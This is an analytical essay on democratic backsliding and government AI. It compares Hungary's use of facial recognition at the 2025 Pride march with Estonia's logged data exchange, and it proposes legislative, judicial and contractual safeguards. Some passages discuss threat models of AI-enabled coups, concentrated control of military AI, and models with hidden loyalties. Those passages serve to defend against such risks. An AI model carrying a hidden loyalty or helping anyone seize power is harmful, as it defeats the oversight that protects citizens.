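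### What Orbán's government did before AI

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. It enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and changed how parliament nominated them. It also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out many senior judges before the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the change in 2012.

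The media followed a similar course. Fidesz nominated every member of a new Media Council, which gained power over broadcasters in 2010. The largest opposition newspaper, Népszabadság, closed suddenly in 2016. In 2018 pro-government owners gave more than 400 outlets to one foundation, and the government exempted the transfer from competition review. The government had already used state advertising to reward loyal outlets and punish others.

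The government cut short the term of the independent data protection commissioner, a little-known watchdog, and replaced the office with a new authority in 2012. The EU court ruled in 2014 that this had violated the office's independence. Few people would have connected the change with facial recognition at the time, but when police later became able to search faces widely, the country had already lost the watchdog best placed to object.

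In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that break a law restricting what children may see about homosexuality, which in practice meant the Budapest Pride march. It also let police use facial recognition to identify people who committed any petty offence, including attending a banned assembly. The maximum fine was 200,000 forints, about 500 euros. The government said it was protecting children.

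The system compares images with photographs that people gave the state for identity documents. That counts as a merged database, because police could now search identity records when investigating petty offences. It was also an early sign, because Parliament passed the rules three months before the march and more than a year before the election.

The march went ahead on 28 June 2025 with more than 100,000 people, by most estimates. Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, had declared it a city event. Police did not try to stop it and later said they would not fine those who attended. Prosecutors instead charged the mayor, a public figure they could identify without facial recognition.

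Police may have decided not to fine the marchers because they or their superiors did not want to punish so many people shortly before an election. That would mean officials could still decline to use the software. Or the government may have mainly wanted the threat to deter people, and misjudged how many would defy it. The decision not to fine the marchers supports marking the warning sign that no one can refuse as absent, but it does not show that police left the system switched off.

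| Indicator | Dated evidence | Government's explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can refuse | Police decline to fine Pride marchers, 2025 | People could have thought the march was legal | Absent |
| Fewer lawyers and watchdogs | Data protection commissioner removed early, 2012 | A new authority would do the job | Unknown, since the change came long before the AI |
| Merged databases | Identity photographs searchable for all petty offences, 2025 | Public order and child protection | Present |
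| Targeted enforcement | Facial recognition at banned assemblies, 2025 | The ban protects children | Unknown |
| Direct command | Police use the system under the usual ministry, 2025 | None needed | Absent |
| The other five | Little public evidence about AI | None | Unknown |

### What Orbán's defeat shows

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won Hungary's election on 12 April 2026. With nearly all ballots counted, it had 53.6 percent of the vote to Fidesz's 37.8 percent (RFE/RL, *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*). Turnout was a record 79.5 percent (PISM, *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections*, 2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that many people had doubted Orbán would concede, but he congratulated Magyar surprisingly early on election night.

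Orbán's defeat does not prove that the earlier warnings were false alarms, because an entrenched government can still lose an election. He stayed in office for 16 years with most of the media on his side, and it took the highest turnout since the fall of communism to remove him. The result showed that elections still mattered, contrary to what some observers had concluded, but others had been right to call them unfair.

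The electoral system magnified Tisza's victory. *Hungary election* (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, 2026) reports that Tisza won 138 of the 199 seats and Fidesz won 55. That gave Tisza 69 percent of the seats for less than 54 percent of the vote. Fidesz had designed rules that favoured the largest party, which in this election was Tisza. Formal entrenchment can therefore fail suddenly if a leader loses the public support it was built on.

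Tisza won five more seats than the 133 it needed to change the constitution. With six fewer, Magyar would have faced something like Poland's problem after 2023. The previous government's appointees, including constitutional judges with 12-year terms, could have blocked much of his program, and he would have lacked the votes to change the rules that protected them. The result is better evidence of how deep entrenchment had gone in elections than in the courts and other offices, because a majority this large can overcome obstacles that would have stopped a smaller one.

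The same majority is also a reason to keep watching Magyar's government, because it gives them the power that Orbán's government used in 2010, and good intentions don't limit that power. Observers can start by checking the current text of the 2025 facial recognition rules. A government that keeps those rules for its own use should get the same verdict as the one that wrote them.

### Why Estonia looks alarming and mostly isn't

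Estonia's agencies exchange data through X-Road, which dates from 2001. An official handling a benefit claim can get the claimant's address from the population register instead of asking for it again. Software decides some routine claims without an official. In the 2023 parliamentary election, slightly more than half of voters voted online. A rater who looked only for linked records, automated decisions and software in elections would find all three in Estonia.

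Under X-Road, each agency keeps its own database and agrees which others may query it, and the system records each exchange. For much of their data, residents can log in to a government website and see which bodies have looked at it. The Data Protection Inspectorate can punish officials who look people up out of curiosity. Since no single office controls the searches, the merged-database indicator is absent.

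Access logs protect people only if somebody reads them and can act on what they find. Estonia has several such people, including the Chancellor of Justice, an independent official who reviews whether laws and agencies respect the constitution. In 2025, Estonian police suspended their use of a network of cameras that read number plates after the press and the Chancellor questioned its legal basis. The United States government, by contrast, kept defending SAVE after a court had ruled against it.

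Online voting has faced similar scrutiny. Estonia's president challenged the online voting law in 2005, and the Supreme Court upheld it after a public case. An electoral committee that includes judges supervises elections, voters can replace an online vote with a paper one, and losing parties can take complaints to the Supreme Court. In 2017, when researchers found a security flaw in about 750,000 identity cards, the government announced it weeks before local elections that relied on them. A government that wanted to manipulate online voting would have had good reason to hide the flaw.

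| Indicator | Evidence | Government's explanation | Safeguard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can refuse | Software decides routine benefit claims | Faster payments | Claimants can appeal | Unknown |
| Merged databases | Data exchange since 2001 | People give information only once | Separate databases and access logs | Absent |
| Exemption from scrutiny | Some police searches do not appear in the public log | Criminals should not learn of an investigation | Watchdogs can inspect them | Unknown |
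| Courts ignored or outrun | Police suspend number-plate cameras, 2025 | The law needed to be clearer | The Chancellor of Justice and the courts | Absent |
| Direct command | Majority vote online, 2023 | Convenience | Electoral committee and Supreme Court | Absent |
| The other five | Little public evidence of misuse | None | Courts and a free press | Unknown |

Hungary and Estonia are both bound by EU data protection law, so the wording of the law cannot explain the difference between them. Estonia's watchdogs have remained independent, and its governments have usually done what they asked. But a coalition with enough votes could narrow the Chancellor's powers or hide more searches from the log. Either would be an early sign, even if the software stayed the same.

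AI could also make the log less useful. If an AI agent made thousands of queries for a ministry, a resident would see the ministry's name but not the instructions the agent was given, so the log would need to record those too.

### Which signs involved AI

An observer can separate the two kinds of sign by asking whether the government could have done the same thing without AI, and how many more people it would have needed.

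Most of the serious damage in Hungary did not require AI. The government used its parliamentary majority to capture the courts, and it gained control over the media mostly through money and licences. In the United States, the dismissals, the weaker job protection and the cuts to oversight offices were also familiar methods. SAVE is an intermediate case. Governments could have used ordinary software to match names against records decades ago, so it belongs with automation more broadly. But it still reduced the number of people whose cooperation the government needed, because checking 60 million voters one by one would have required a very large number of clerks.

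AI mattered more in three cases. Facial recognition would have let Hungarian police identify a crowd without stopping anyone. Checking the papers of 100,000 marchers, at ten minutes each, would take almost 17,000 officer-hours. The monitoring reported at the EPA would be impractical without software that can read every message and judge its tone. The dispute over Anthropic's limits could not have happened with ordinary software, which has no usage policy on surveillance for a government to object to.

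None of the three cases provably increased the leader's power. Hungarian police did not fine anyone for marching, nobody confirmed the EPA monitoring, and Anthropic's dispute concerned uses that the government says it may never need. The evidence by late 2026 therefore supports only the limited conclusion that AI had begun to appear in governments' attempts to remove checks on their power, while older methods did nearly all the damage.

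### Where fair raters would disagree

Two people who apply the definitions honestly could still disagree on several points. In each case, a particular document would settle most of the disagreement.

| Question | One reading | The other reading | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the Pentagon remove a safeguard? | It removed limits on surveillance and weapons | It refused to give a company a veto | Contracts with the replacement suppliers, and the legal advice on domestic surveillance |
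| Did officials defy the SAVE ruling in California? | The list came from the banned system | It came from a source they could lawfully search | A record of the databases they searched in October |
| Does the US task force control AI? | It puts intelligence, personnel and military AI under the president | It coordinates policy | Its founding order, including any power over purchases |
| Did Hungary target its opponents? | Police searched the marchers' faces and kept the results | The law was an empty threat | The facial recognition system's search logs for summer 2025 |
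| Can anyone stop Estonia's benefit software? | Claimants lose money before a person looks | A person reviews any refusal in time | The number of automated refusals, and how many officials reversed |

Some of these documents may soon become easier to get. From January, Democratic committee chairs in the US Congress will be able to subpoena the California records and the task force's founding order, although the administration may fight the subpoenas in court. In Hungary, Magyar's ministers have inherited the search logs and have little reason to protect their predecessors. If the ministers publish the logs, outsiders could compare what they suspected in 2025 with what the police did.

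## Decide what a warning should set off

Subpoenaed records and search logs may eventually show whether a warning was right, but often too late to act on it. A warning is more useful if legislators, judges and auditors have already agreed how they will respond.

### Why people ignore warnings

The political scientist Laura Gamboa studies how oppositions resist elected leaders who try to escape limits on their power. She told Gultasli in the interview *By the Time the Authoritarian Threat Becomes Evident, It’s Usually Too Late* that such leaders avoid open illegality because being known as a dictator is damaging. It is hard to convince people that democracy is in danger when the president seems only to be proposing a constitutional reform or calling a plebiscite, and a software contract looks even more harmless than either.

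People who could act also have reasons to wait. A judge or committee chair who intervenes early suffers politically right away, and if the intervention works, nobody sees the harm it prevented. The government's supporters will probably treat the warning as an attack, and the government can deny that it is true, as the South Korean president's office did months before he declared martial law.

People can agree on a response more easily before they know whom it will restrain. Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful leaders have reason to support protections against AI-enabled coups, because none of them can know who will be in a position to attempt one. A legislature could therefore pass rules that take effect only after the next election, although the country would have less protection until then.

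A 1993 US law already bars states from systematically purging their voter lists in the 90 days before a federal election, no matter who is in power. Courts still disagree about which removals count as systematic, but nobody has to prove that a purge is partisan.

Written rules also make it easier for courts to act. Gamboa told Gultasli that Colombia's Constitutional Court restrained President Álvaro Uribe mainly by enforcing the existing procedure for constitutional amendments, after opposition lawmakers had pointed out where Congress broke it. Some scholars hoped Mexico's Supreme Court would block a recent judicial reform on the theory that an amendment may not replace the constitution. But no Mexican court had used that theory before, and introducing it against a very popular government would have been hard. A judge ruling on a new kind of AI system will face a similar difficulty unless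 the legislature has already written the rule.

### What has reversed backsliding

A democracy that starts to decline usually breaks down. In a January 2025 policy brief, V-Dem counted 64 declines that began in democracies between 1994 and 2023. Of the 49 with a known outcome, 41 (84 percent) ended in breakdown. If democracy survives in all 15 undecided cases, the rate will fall to 64 percent.

But breakdown is often temporary. Democracy returned after 54 percent of the breakdowns since 1994, in what V-Dem calls a U-turn. In successful recoveries, the decline stopped after about four years on average and began to reverse after about six, which is roughly one electoral cycle. No democracy that broke down had regained its earlier level after more than ten years of decline, with the possible exception of Bolivia.

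V-Dem credits most of the recent U-turns to combinations of independent courts, fair elections, broad opposition coalitions and large, sustained protests, although protests can also lead to more repression. It found that legislatures could do very little once a democratic decline had started. South Korea's opposition-controlled Assembly did defeat a sudden power grab, but a leader who erodes democracy gradually often has a majority in the legislature.

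These findings may make resistance look more effective than it is, because the easier cases are more likely to end in recovery. A country with an unpopular leader and independent courts might recover whatever the opposition does. V-Dem reports that efforts to protect elections played a role in almost half of the U-turns since 2000, but the brief doesn't report how often similar efforts failed. The advice to act early has the same weakness, since declines that ended quickly may have been shallower from the start.

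The definition also makes recoveries look quick. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts a recovery as part of the same episode only if it follows within five years of the end of the decline, which excludes later recoveries.

Many recoveries also don't last. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examined 68 U-turns between 1900 and 2022. In 36 of them, the country was not a democracy at either the start or the end. About four in five of the returns to democracy before 1994 lasted at least five years. Since then only two have, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries had stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

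Bianchi and colleagues think one reason is that new governments are reluctant to give up powers their predecessors acquired. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema won the presidency in 2021 after his predecessor had jailed him on false treason charges. His government stopped treating criticism of the president as a crime, but later prevented opposition parties from organizing and introduced an intrusive cybercrime law. A new government would face the same temptation to keep software that monitors officials. A change of leader may not be enough, so a lasting response has to dismantle such a system or restrict it by law.

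The newest cases have had mixed results. In V-Dem's 2026 report, Nord and colleagues list ten U-turns under way, five of which began before democracy had broken down. Guatemala has fully recovered, but Poland is still below its 2015 level and Zambia is slipping back towards autocracy.

Hungary may become the clearest exception to the ten-year pattern, because Orbán governed for 16 years. *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026), by the Polish think tank OSW, reports that the new government has used its constitutional majority and high public trust to reshape the state quickly. In *How Is Hungary’s New Government Doing?*, Carothers (2026) also sees energetic progress, with occasional stumbles. It will take years to tell whether the recovery lasts.

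### Why some resistance backfires

Tactics can also explain why some leaders fail. *Opposition at the Margins* (Gamboa 2017) uses 88 interviews and archival records to compare Uribe's Colombia with Hugo Chávez's Venezuela. Both presidents tried to weaken the checks on their power and stay in office longer. Uribe remained very popular but failed, while Chávez was unpopular between 2001 and 2003 and still succeeded, so popularity alone cannot explain the difference.

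Gamboa separates an opposition's methods from its goals. An opposition can work through courts, the legislature and elections, or outside these institutions through protests, strikes, boycotts and coups. Its goal can be to block the president's measures or to remove the president before the term ends. She argues that the damaging combination is trying to force out an elected president by methods outside the institutions, which loses the opposition sympathy at home and abroad and gives the president an excuse for repression.

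In Venezuela, parts of the opposition backed a brief coup in 2002. Opposition parties then boycotted the 2005 legislative election, which left Chávez's allies with every seat. Colombia's opposition stayed in Congress and used legislative procedures to delay and weaken Uribe's bills. The courts kept their independence, and in 2010 the Constitutional Court stopped Uribe from seeking a third term.

Two countries are too few to establish a general rule, and an opposition may turn to desperate methods because its position is already worse. Gamboa acknowledges in *How Oppositions Fight Back* that moderate methods also need strong support for democracy at home and abroad, and uses El Salvador as an example of what happens without it. Moderate methods may not be enough once a government controls the institutions. Bernardo Arévalo won Guatemala's presidency in 2023, but it took mass protests led by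 Indigenous communities to make sure he could take office. The protesters worked outside the institutions, but their goal was to defend an election result.

This evidence favours responses that target a particular AI system over demands that the leader resign. People who voted for the leader can more easily support limits on a database than an attempt to overturn their vote.

### Match the response to the evidence

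| Evidence | Response | Who can usually order it | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator with a plausible innocent explanation | Request the contract, instructions and logs, and audit the system | Legislators and auditors | When the records answer the question |
| Several indicators with different innocent explanations | Put conditions on further purchases, ask a court to review the system, and protect staff who report abuses | Legislatures and courts | When an independent test shows that the agency meets the conditions |
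| A document or court finding that a system breaks the law or bypasses a check | Suspend that system | Courts, or a legislature that controls its funding | When a court or inspector confirms that the agency has fixed the fault |

A request for documents should include an order to keep the logs, since an agency could otherwise delete them before answering. If the agency refuses on security grounds, an inspector with a clearance can read the records. If it refuses the inspector too, stronger measures are reasonable even though nobody has proved an abuse.

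The law should protect whistleblowers before any warning appears. Once several indicators point the same way, a legislature can also tell the staff concerned how to report safely and ask a court to block reprisals.

A suspension works only if the agency can manage without the software. A judge will hesitate to switch off a benefits system if claimants can't be paid without it. A contract could therefore require the agency to show once a year that its staff can take over the most important cases for a month.

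These steps are too slow for armed AI systems, which could determine the outcome of a sudden power grab within hours, so their strongest safeguards have to be in place before anyone deploys them. Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. More tentatively, they suggest banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

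### What each actor can do, and what anyone has tried

Legislatures have the widest choice of tools. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should approve individual AI systems for particular functions instead of funding AI in general. Congress could then approve software for sorting mail without allowing its use for sorting protesters. They also ask whether people should be able to sue the federal government for damages if its AI violates their rights, and whether AI could help legislators negotiate and draft a bill quickly enough to stop an abuse.

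Courts need time as well as better tools. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how judges can keep their power to stop an unlawful action if AI can complete it before they rule. A simple answer would be to briefly delay automated decisions that are hard to undo, such as removing a voter from the rolls just before an election. Systems that obey court orders automatically might also help, but they would need a reliable way to verify that an order is genuine and check whether a higher court has overturned it.

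Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers log how people use their models and review the patterns, because misuse may become visible only over many sessions. They also want representatives of all major parties to be told what the most capable systems can do. They would share AI for strategy and planning widely, give AI for cyberattacks first to the people who defend critical systems, and have several public bodies oversee military AI.

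| Proposal | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|
| Public inventories and audits of government AI | Yes, in several countries, with large gaps |
| Suspending one system | Yes. A US court blocked the SAVE overhaul, and Estonian police stopped using number-plate cameras |
| A supplier's limits on government use | Yes, but the US government dropped Anthropic for keeping them |
| Access to the same models for all three branches | Partly. The US government arranged an offer in 2025 |
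| Several suppliers for military AI | Partly. The US military has several, though apparently not as a safeguard against a coup |
| AI that obeys court orders automatically | No known case |
| AI that alerts the legislature to abuses | No known case |

The measures that have been tried therefore mostly rely on people and ordinary law, while the automatic ones are still only ideas. Inventories and audits can find problems, but nobody has shown that they prevent entrenchment.

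Davidson and colleagues hope that contracts will protect against abuse because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. But as the Anthropic dispute shows, a government can punish a supplier that refuses new terms and buy from another. A limit written into law would bind every supplier, so the government could not escape it by switching companies.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that some leaders will attempt a power grab only if they see an easy opportunity, and that other powerful people may defend rules that already exist. This is a good reason to adopt safeguards early, but it offers little help where the leader already controls the legislature and the courts.

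### What the safeguards would cost

Human review slows public services. If reviewing each of 4,800 daily decisions took ten minutes, an agency would need 100 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. If 5 percent of those decisions were coercive and the agency reviewed only those, it would need five. Reserving careful review for decisions that can take away someone's liberty, income or vote would keep most of the benefits of automation.

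Checks can also delay policies that their supporters value. Gamboa strongly supported Colombia's 2016 peace process, but its Constitutional Court refused to let the president pass the necessary laws without amendments from Congress. The delay weakened parts of the agreement. She told Gultasli that she still prefers this outcome, because a later president whom she distrusts would have inherited the same shortcut. Likewise, a government's supporters can ask whether they would give its AI system to their opponents.

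A second drawback is that a supplier's right to refuse can shift power from an elected government to an AI company. The company's leaders might also have a secret agenda, so Davidson and colleagues want outside auditors to check models for hidden loyalties.

Giving suppliers a narrow right to refuse would be safer. The law could list the forbidden uses, and the contract could let the supplier suspend service only for those uses, with an immediate appeal to a judge. The supplier would still influence the outcome by deciding when to object, but it would have to defend its decision in public. Both sides would also need to continue essential services during the appeal, so that neither could use a hospital or a benefits office to pressure the other.

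Opposition parties could also misuse the responses for partisan gain, for example by demanding records about every harmless chatbot or the suspension of software that carries out a policy they dislike.

Requiring the governing party's consent would prevent this, but it would also let the government block an investigation of itself. Germany's constitution offers a compromise for the early stages, because a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the country's main legislative chamber, can force the chamber to open an inquiry. A similar rule could let a minority of legislators obtain documents about government AI but leave any suspension to a court.

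The court has to be even-handed too. Gamboa attributes part of the Colombian court's strength to its practice of ruling both for and against the government, which made it harder for Uribe to portray the judges as opponents. Auditors can earn similar trust by publishing the investigations that found nothing wrong.
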